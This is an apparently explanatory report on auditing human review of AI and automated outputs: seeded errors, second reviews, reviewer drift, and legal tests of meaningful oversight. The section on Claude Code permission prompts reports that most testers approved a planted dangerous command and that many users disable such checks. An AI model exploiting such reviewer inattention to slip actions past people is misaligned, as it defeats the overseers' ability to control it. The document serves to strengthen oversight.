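Meta tests its reviewers every two weeks on cases that experts have already decided, and also mixes such cases into their ordinary work without telling them. The tests led Meta to reallocate reviewers more than 70 times. When reviewers began catching far fewer failures on one product, an investigation raised the share they caught from 58% to 80%. On another product, the share of knowledge gaps they caught rose from 24% to 81%. Meta investigated because the initial figures were unusually low, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

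When reviewers improve, they may temporarily agree less, because some who used to pass nearly everything start to notice faults before the others do. Luo and Gao therefore judge reviewers by their accuracy against audited labels and use agreement only to help diagnose problems.

They also tracked reviewers and scorers continuously for four and a half months, for one chatbot in one region. The scorers' net detection rate on model failures rose by 0.55, and their other three rates rose by 0.17 to 0.28. The reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16.

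The improvement then stopped. Over the next ten weeks, most rates changed by no more than 0.05, and the scorers' rate on missing knowledge fell by 0.07, about two-fifths of its earlier gain.

After that, the audit found no disagreements with the reviewers' labels on any measure, which would give the reviewers a perfect net detection rate of 1. But the audit can measure reviewers' mistakes only if the auditors reach their own verdicts and sometimes reject a label. Auditors who just confirm the labels also produce no disagreements, however many errors the labels contain. The people working with AI had scored about 0.6 on model failures, so reviewers are unlikely to have suddenly become perfect on every measure. Luo and Gao don't explain what happened, but they rightly call human accuracy unmeasurable from that point and advise against reporting a figure for it.

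This is an observational study by Meta's staff, with no comparison group. During the same months, Meta revised its guidelines, released new scorers, trained reviewers and changed the audit samples, so the study can't show which of these helped. Experts also revised some reference labels while settling disputes. If those revisions tended to favour the scorers, part of the measured improvement came from changes to the labels. The study is good evidence that an audit can expose a useless scorer, but weaker evidence that this process repaired it.

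### Testing a correction before approving it

The insurer should test its correction on claims that, like anchor items, nobody has used to fit or tune it. In the expert-panel study of hospital diagnoses, the models' average marks matched the experts' exactly after isotonic regression, but the method guarantees this on the data used for fitting. Claims from a later month make a better test than a random part of the original sample because they also show whether the correction still works on new cases.

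The old and new versions should score the same items, so that a difference in their results can't come from one version getting easier claims. For a rewritten scorer, the approver should see how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Suppose that on 200 items the new version corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes but makes five new ones. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The insurer would need more items before calling the new version an improvement, and someone should read the five new mistakes to judge how serious they are.

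The approver also needs to know how the correction will affect people's work. Once 90% becomes 78%, claims that staff used to pay at once fall below the 90% cut-off and need further enquiries. Even if the correction is right, managers have to provide staff for these enquiries or accept a different cut-off.

A named person who did not build the correction should then approve it before it goes live, as happens at Netflix when the software retunes a scorer. The insurer's record could be as short as this.

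| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Correct: divide the log-odds by 1.74 from 15 April |
| Scope | Classifier version 3.2, household claims, March rules |
| Data for fitting | Blind verdicts on first-quarter claims, including all 1,000 marked 90% |
| Test on new claims marked 90% | 231 of 300 right (77%, give or take 5 points); old figure 90%, new figure 78% |
| Test on new claims marked 70% | 122 of 200 right (61%, give or take 7 points); old figure 70%, new figure 62% |
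| Known weakness | Water damage: 27 of 40 right, too few for a separate correction |
| Unsettled | Frozen pipes in empty houses; managers to decide by 30 April |
| Effect on work | Up to 80 more claims a week need enquiries |
| Fitted by; approved by | R. Osei, analyst; M. Lindqvist, head of claims quality, 14 April |
| Fallback | Staff check every claim if fewer than 65 of the next 100 sampled answers marked 90% are right |
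| Next check | 19 May, or sooner after a new model version, a rule change or a jump in appeals |

The record should link to the claims, verdicts and reasons behind these figures, so that another analyst can repeat the calculation.

Going back to the previous version is not always safe. If the classifier becomes less accurate, restoring the old 90% would make it even more overconfident, so the fallback in this record is human checking. For a rewritten scorer, the old instructions are a more sensible fallback, as long as the supplier still offers the model they were written for. Kleinkop and colleagues' system keeps all past instructions.

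The insurer should also store the classifier's original confidences, because an analyst can reverse temperature scaling by multiplying the log-odds by 1.74 but can't reverse isotonic regression once it has merged several confidences into one. Restoring an earlier version doesn't change past decisions, so each claim's file should show which version staff relied on. If a correction turns out to be wrong, staff can then find the affected claims and reopen them.

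## Detecting approval without checking

If the insurer's correction fails, it will have staff check every claim instead. This protects policyholders only if staff read the files, and no one can tell from the approval log whether they do.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose staff approve 97% of 1,000 outputs. That rate is right if 970 outputs are sound and staff reject only the other 30, but very different reviewers can produce the same rate.

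| Reviewer | Errors among 1,000 outputs | Errors rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Approval rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |
| Catches only obvious errors | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 15% |

An approval log can't distinguish these reviewers because it doesn't record the errors that nobody caught.

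The approval rate is more useful when compared with a blind sample. In the insurer's case, staff approved 890 claims when only 780 of the answers were correct, so at least 110 approvals were wrong, and more if staff also rejected some correct answers. The comparison can't prove that staff missed errors unless the approval rate is higher than the share of correct outputs, so it would not catch the reviewer who rejects at random.

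### Seeded errors

Seeding ordinary outputs with known errors measures more directly how many errors staff catch. Suppose the insurer takes 40 old claims for which senior reviewers have settled the right answer, attaches a wrong answer to each, and mixes about three a week into the staff's normal work. If staff catch 10 of them by the end of the quarter, their catch rate is 25%.

With so few seeded errors, the true rate could be quite different. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ items, the Wilson formula gives a 95% range of

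$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 10 out of 40, the range is about 14% to 40%. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that staff catch less than half of such errors, but it can't conclude much about any one person. If ten people each receive four seeded errors, someone who catches a quarter of errors in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of catching none of the four.

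The result also helps to estimate how many real errors staff approved. Suppose they rejected 40 real errors in the same quarter. If they catch 25% of errors, there were about 160, and they approved about 120 of them. Using the range of 14% to 40%, they approved between about 60 and 240.

This estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Copying errors that blind reviewers found in earlier samples is safer than inventing new ones. But the copied errors will still exclude those too subtle for the blind reviewers to find, so the catch rate will probably be a little too high.

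A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 seeded errors, so the insurer should also have someone check a sample of the rejected claims to see how many were sound.

The insurer must make sure a seeded error can't do any damage. Its software should block any payment or refusal on a seeded claim, whatever staff decide, and leave these claims out of the classifier's accuracy figures. Managers should tell staff about the tests, but not which claims are seeded.

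### Time, appeals and second reviews

Managers can sometimes tell that nobody could be checking properly just by comparing the workload with the hours available. Hiroki Naito sets out the condition in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on human review. If $V$ outputs arrive in a period, each needs $L$ hours of review, and reviewers have $C$ hours, then proper review is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C.$$

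If a proper check takes six minutes, checking the insurer's 4,000 claims a quarter takes 400 hours. Staff with only 100 hours would average 90 seconds per claim. Hiring may not solve this for long, because if the number of claims grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices that less time leads to more lenient review. When a promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

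Records of individual decisions can show that someone approved a file without checking it, but they can't prove that someone checked. A person who approves a twelve-page file in five seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have spent the time on something else. Staff who know that managers track their times can leave each file open for longer. An insurer could also record whether staff opened the document that decides the claim, though they may open it without reading it.

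Successful appeals are harder to interpret because, like the rescoring requests in Texas, they cover only disputed cases. Suppose staff approve 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused policyholders appeal and 2% of the others do, the insurer receives 28 appeals and should uphold 10. It could report that 36% of appeals succeed or that it reverses 1% of refusals, but neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10%.

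The files behind those ten reversals are more informative than either percentage. If the plumber's report was already in the file when a member of staff approved the refusal, that person missed or misread it. If the policyholder sent the report with the appeal, the reversal doesn't show whether staff had checked.

A second review of approved claims can find errors that nobody appeals. Suppose staff have caught 110 errors among the "90% sure" claims and approved the other 890. The insurer draws 200 of the approved claims at random, and new reviewers find 25 wrong answers (12.5%). That implies about 111 errors among all 890, so staff caught roughly half of the total. Allowing for sampling error, their catch rate is between about 42% and 61%.

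Second reviews of approved items use real errors, so nobody has to guess how realistic the errors are. But if only 1% of approvals were wrong, 200 second reviews would find about two errors, and seeded errors would give a clearer answer for the same effort.

The second reviewers must not see the first decision, or they may simply confirm it. This may be one reason Meta's auditors eventually found no disagreements. Second reviewers will also miss some errors. If they caught only two-thirds of the errors in the example, the staff's catch rate would appear to be about 60% instead of 50%.

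### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic ran a large test with seeded errors on users of Claude Code, its AI coding agent. The agent can ask its user to approve or reject a command before running it. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests. It acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine, so this figure alone can't show that users are careless.

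For the test, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

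That fall suggests people stop reading prompts as they get used to approving them. But people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, which would put more careless testers in the later results. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random or how many testers saw the command late. The insurer could separate the two explanations by giving each member of staff several seeded claims at random points in a shift and comparing each person's early and late results.

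The testers also weren't working on their own projects. They had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. The 13.6% figure is therefore strong evidence that people can approve obvious dangers, but it isn't a reliable estimate for developers at work, let alone for claims staff.

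Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding a low catch rate for people.

The company's usage data show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a sound plan because they want something else. So the gap shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans.

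The approval rate also leaves out prompts that people have disabled. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point turned off either permission checks or prompts about shell commands. An organisation that reports how often staff approve outputs should also report how often they skip the review.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even people who are trying to find errors miss more of them when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

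Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that 125 new American screeners found a larger share of the targets when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images appeared in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

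People's chance of spotting a target depends on how common that type of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's staff could likewise be good at catching misread dates, which they see every day, but poor at catching a forged report.

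A more accurate system may therefore make its reviewers less effective, though it can still leave fewer errors overall. At the rates in the 2005 experiment, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images that contained 500, and 3 in 1,000 images that contained 10. If managers assumed that staff who caught 93% of errors when errors were common would still do so when errors were rare, they would underestimate the final error rate by a factor of about four.

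Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or they may need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that the main cause is attention drifting away from the task.

Simple remedies have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that did not reduce the effect, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image a person hadn't looked at. Video recording made people more accurate overall but did not reduce the effect. So a rule that keeps the insurer's approve button inactive for 30 seconds probably won't help much.

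Nearly all this research involves searching images, which is a different task from reading a claim file. The insurer's errors are also not rare now, since 22% of the "90% sure" answers are wrong. The findings are more relevant to permission prompts, where a dangerous command may appear once in hundreds of requests, and to any system that has become accurate enough for reviewers to expect no errors.

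### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it sees a message that the threat was fictional. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats they catch. Many airports, following EU rules, take screeners with a low hit rate off duty until they have had more training and passed a test.

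*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. Fifty-one screeners there then rated a sample of 600 of these images. The ratings indicated that 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images with the fake threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

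Screeners who learn to recognise these flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The insurer would have the same problem if all its seeded claims had last year's dates or came from the same retired policy.

Covert tests give a more realistic measure because a person carries a real or mock weapon through the checkpoint. *TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons* (Bach, 2017) reported that undercover investigators at American airports got mock weapons and explosives through "in the ballpark" of 80% of the time, according to an ABC News source. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88% hit rate at the European airport, because the countries and test items were different and the American failures also included faults in equipment and procedures. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, American airport security uses both fictional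 images and covert tests. The insurer could do something similar by occasionally submitting a complete false claim through its ordinary website.

Fake threats may also help screeners stay attentive. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not, and screeners said the work became more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the authorities keep performance data secret, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the benefit.

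Becker and colleagues tested the idea more directly. In one experiment, 81 students searched screens for a T or an O among similar shapes. Of the 150 ordinary screens, 15 contained a T and 15 an O. The experimenters then added 50 screens that always contained a target, with one of the two letters appearing in 80% of them. Students' success at finding that letter on the ordinary screens rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

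In one version of another experiment, every planted target was the same letter, and students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that people tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted screens, which may explain the result. If the insurer's seeded errors all involve misread dates, staff may get better at checking dates without catching more false statements about the cause of a leak. Their score on the seeded errors would then rise while most real errors still got through.

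The planted targets in these experiments also made up a quarter of the screens (50 of 200), whereas the insurer's 40 seeded claims would be about 1% of its quarterly work. Forty claims are enough to measure the catch rate but probably too few to make staff more attentive.

Short bursts of practice might take fewer resources. In the study of newly trained American screeners, a burst of frequent targets with feedback improved performance afterwards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which such bursts were the only one of seven remedies that raised detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, although their task was so easy that people rarely gave false alarms.

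Two people could also check each item. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that breast screening with planted known cases was no more sensitive than double screening. The insurer might therefore use seeded claims to measure how well staff check, and pay for a second reader on the claims where a missed error would cost most.

### Cigna's bulk denials

A case against Cigna, an American health insurer, shows how the time reviewers spend on each item can become legal evidence. Cigna's PxDx software compares a patient's treatment with the diagnosis on the claim. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

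No doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But the speed of the reviews doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, because a treatment that doesn't match the diagnosis may be a valid reason to refuse payment. To find out, Cigna could have had other doctors review a random sample of the denied claims without telling them the claims had been denied.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. Cigna told ProPublica that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

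Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case in 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. But he let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor assess whether care was necessary. A company that promises human review may therefore have to defend the quality of that review even where no AI law requires it.

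As of 24 August 2026, the California court had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were genuine. The parties were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that day, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposes that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent other patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Two plaintiffs remain after another left the case on 12 August, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

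### What the law counts as human review

European law treats some decisions as automated even when a person has approved them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, decisions that legislation authorises and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

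A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by simply adding an approval button. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data-protection regulators say that human involvement has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's result without really influencing it, the regulators still regard the decision as automated.

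Drivers invoked this rule against Uber, which had closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A Dutch district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act.

In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders, the Court of Justice of the European Union also looked beyond who formally made the decision. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A company whose staff nearly always follow a score therefore needs evidence that they also consider other information, although a low rate of overturned decisions shouldn't by itself be treated as proof that they don't.

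The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through system design. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to software that ranks job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

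Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or time per decision, so an organisation has to find its own way to show that oversight works. Punzi and colleagues point out that when a recruitment system relies on another company's model, the recruitment firm may not get enough technical information to show that it complies, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It would have taken effect on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, and the later one to AI in certain regulated products.

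The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of household claims, so Article 14 would probably not cover the insurer's classifier. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if the insurer refuses a European customer's claim. The Uber ruling depended on what the company could show, so the insurer should keep records of who reviewed each refusal, what training they had, which documents they opened and whether they could overturn the classifier's decision without asking a manager. It should also keep the results of its seeded errors and second reviews.

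## Keeping reviewers' own standards steady

A reviewer can read every document in a file and still apply a different standard than they did in spring. Seeded errors may not reveal this, since a reviewer who has become stricter will catch at least as many of them as before. At the insurer, reviewers passed 780 of the 1,000 "90% sure" answers in one quarter and 740 in the next. If stricter reviewing caused the whole drop, lowering the classifier's confidences would be a mistake.

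Reviewers' verdicts can change because people tire during a session, become gradually harsher or more lenient, revise their criteria after seeing more outputs, or lose skill through working with AI. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Fatigue within a session

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning, a measure known as specificity.

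Mou and colleagues also analysed a set of labels for everyday images. They found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. This shows that people can pass attention checks and still become less accurate, but it doesn't show how common the problem is, because the nine were picked out for their declines.

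Reviewers' fatigue can bias a comparison between two versions of a system. Suppose two versions of the classifier are each right on 80% of claims. Reviewers catch every error, but as they tire they wrongly fail more sound answers, 5% in the morning and 10% in the afternoon. If they judge the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the old version appears to be 76% accurate and the new one 72%. Mixing the two versions' answers randomly throughout the day would give both a score of about 74%, which is still too low but no longer makes the new version look worse. Shorter sessions would reduce the number of sound answers that reviewers wrongly fail.

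Difficult material may have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues asked people to evaluate chatbots over three rounds and found that the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The tasks and evaluation forms changed each round, so the study can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of difficulty.

Mou and colleagues propose software that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and gives more cases to the AI when the expert's accuracy drops. This improved accuracy in simulations, but it wouldn't suit a ratification sample, because every claim in the sample needs a human verdict and the insurer rarely learns straight away whether a reviewer was right.

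### Exam markers who become harsher or more lenient

Exam researchers have studied slower changes for decades. In 2000, Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen reported on 16 trained raters who marked children's writing over seven days. Ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. In 2009, Carol Myford and Edward Wolfe found that some raters on an American English literature exam became more or less accurate as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the marking scale. An average can hide this second kind of change, because a marker who stops giving very high and very low marks may have the same average as before.

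*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency changed over time, which made predictions from one sitting to the next difficult, though not impossible.

The effect on students' scores can still be tiny. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable marking in mathematics, slightly harsher marking of short English answers and mixed changes on essays. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company with an interest in finding stable scores. Its result doesn't contradict the others, though, because individual markers can change a lot while the average barely moves if some become harsher and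 others more lenient.

A small team can't count on random shifts in severity averaging out. If each marker's severity typically moves by one mark, up or down at random, the average of 100 markers typically moves by 0.1 marks, but the average of three moves by about 0.6. A shift in one or two people's severity could therefore noticeably change the insurer's figures.

### Criteria that change during grading

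Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* for a different problem, in which people work out what they want while grading. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks for a language model's outputs.

1. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the developer edits them or adds others.
2. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as computer code or as instructions for an automated scorer.
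3. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check that best matches those marks and reports how closely they agree.

Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

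Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns.

Participants could not have settled some criteria beforehand because nobody knew the question would come up. One participant started to wonder whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable only after the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote just "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others had the same written rule against hashtags, but one wanted Nike left out and the other wanted it included without the symbol.

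Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. A reviewer's verdicts can therefore stay the same after their opinion has changed, which is an argument for asking for written reasons as well.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on final criteria even with more time, because participants' criteria depended on the outputs they happened to see. The study observed nine people in one short session, so it couldn't test that prediction. But it is reasonable to expect that a new version of a model will make new kinds of mistakes that the old standard doesn't cover.

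Experts who draft the standard before seeing any outputs should grade a trial batch, revise the standard, and then regrade the whole batch by the revised version. Otherwise the first and last items will have labels based on different rules.

### How working with AI can change reviewers

People who use AI for a task every day may become worse at doing it without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find polyps during colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

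*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5, and the change was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors.

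The study could not show that AI caused the fall, because the patients, the season or something else may have differed between the two periods. The Hospitalist reports that after the centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it. This makes it unlikely that doctors were saving the AI for particular patients, but it doesn't make the earlier period comparable with the later one.

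Detection also fell more in centres that started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. Chance alone could produce the same pattern, because a centre that does unusually well in one quarter tends to do less well in the next.

The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues replied in the journal with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a prospective trial to compare doctors with different levels of experience, which the Polish study could not do.

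Reading many AI outputs may change people's taste as well as their skill. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers since 2019. Two of the researchers labelled uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. One labelled 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, while the other's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

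The two sets contained different passages, but both people read both sets, so the change in material doesn't easily explain why one person's rate rose and the other's didn't. The first person also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase while labelling. The fall in the second person's rate could be chance.

Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 papers in the second batch because earlier research had found that how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. If the insurer's classifier improves and errors become rare, that alone could change what reviewers count as an error.

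### Telling the causes apart

The insurer can look for different patterns in its records.

| Cause | Likely sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Verdicts change during a session and recover by the next day | Shorten sessions and shuffle the claims |
| Change in severity | Pass rates on old claims move in one direction, across many types of claim and for familiar reasons | Retrain reviewers and adjust the figures in the meantime |
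| Revised criteria | New reasons for failure appear, mostly on one type of claim | Decide whether to change the standard |
| Working with AI | Accuracy on settled claims falls among reviewers who use the classifier every day, but not among others | Give them more unaided work, and have others judge the sample |

Most of these comparisons require people to judge some old items again.

### What an unchanged item can reveal

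In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) show how much difference one repeated item can make. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the participants didn't know it would return.

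Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to match the first set of human ratings. The evaluator then chose the AI ideas for the second round, and these scored 0.29 points higher on average than the first six. Without the repeated idea, the tuning would have appeared to work. But the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points, so

$$0.29 - 0.44 = -0.15.$$

The apparent gain disappeared in their own calculation, which made the subtraction separately for each person and gave −0.156, with a 95% range of −0.77 to 0.45.

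The ratings of the AI ideas rose by $g + d_{\text{AI}}$, where $g$ is the real improvement in the ideas and $d_{\text{AI}}$ is the change in how people rated AI ideas. The rating of the unchanged idea rose by $d_{\text{control}}$. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives $g$ only if $d_{\text{AI}}$ and $d_{\text{control}}$ are equal.

Other results in the study suggest that they may not have been. On average, 2.78 of each person's six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. The ideas that appeared in only one round accounted for a raw gain of 0.57 points. If the overlap was similar for everyone, the repeated AI ideas must have changed by about

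$$\frac{6 \times 0.29 - 3.22 \times 0.57}{2.78} \approx -0.03.$$

People seem to have rated the repeated AI ideas almost the same both times. A separate group of 24 researchers rated all seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Subtracting 0.13 instead of 0.44 would leave a gain of 0.16. The rise of 0.44 could also be due to chance, since its 95% range was −0.12 to 1.01.

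The experiment is therefore a good reason to include repeated items, but it doesn't show that the tuning achieved nothing. One published idea per person was too little to measure the drift well, and that idea may have been too different from the AI ideas to represent them. Individual ratings were also very noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating of the same idea could be measurement error.

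The study found no significant change in how much weight people gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities they rated. If the researchers' standards did change, the researchers probably became more generous but kept the same priorities.

### Hidden repeats at the insurer

The insurer can use the same subtraction to investigate the fall from 780 to 740, with more repeated claims that more closely match the ones in question. It randomly draws 200 of the first quarter's "90% sure" claims and mixes them into the second quarter's sample. The same reviewers judge them again without seeing their earlier verdicts.

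| Answers passed | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims each quarter | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | −4 points |
| The same 200 claims both times | 156 of 200 (78%) | 148 of 200 (74%) | −4 points |

On the repeated claims, the reviewers changed ten verdicts from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. Subtracting the effect of this shift leaves no measured fall in the classifier's accuracy, with a margin of about five points either way. The insurer has no good reason to refit the classifier, though it can't rule out a real fall of a few points.

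The repeats don't show whether the earlier or later verdicts were right. A senior reviewer can find out by judging the 12 claims on which people changed their minds.

The assumption about equal drift matters here too, because the mix of claims can change. Suppose reviewers have become stricter only about water damage and now fail an extra 40% of those answers. If water damage makes up 5% of the repeated claims, the pass rate for those claims falls by two points. If a storm has raised its share of the new claims to 10%, the pass rate for the new claims falls by four points. The insurer would then blame the classifier for a two-point drop that the reviewers caused. Comparing each type of claim separately would avoid this.

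Reviewers may also remember a claim and repeat their old verdict, which would make them look steadier than they are. Dates in the file could reveal which claims are repeats, so the insurer should add some equally old claims that the reviewers have never seen.

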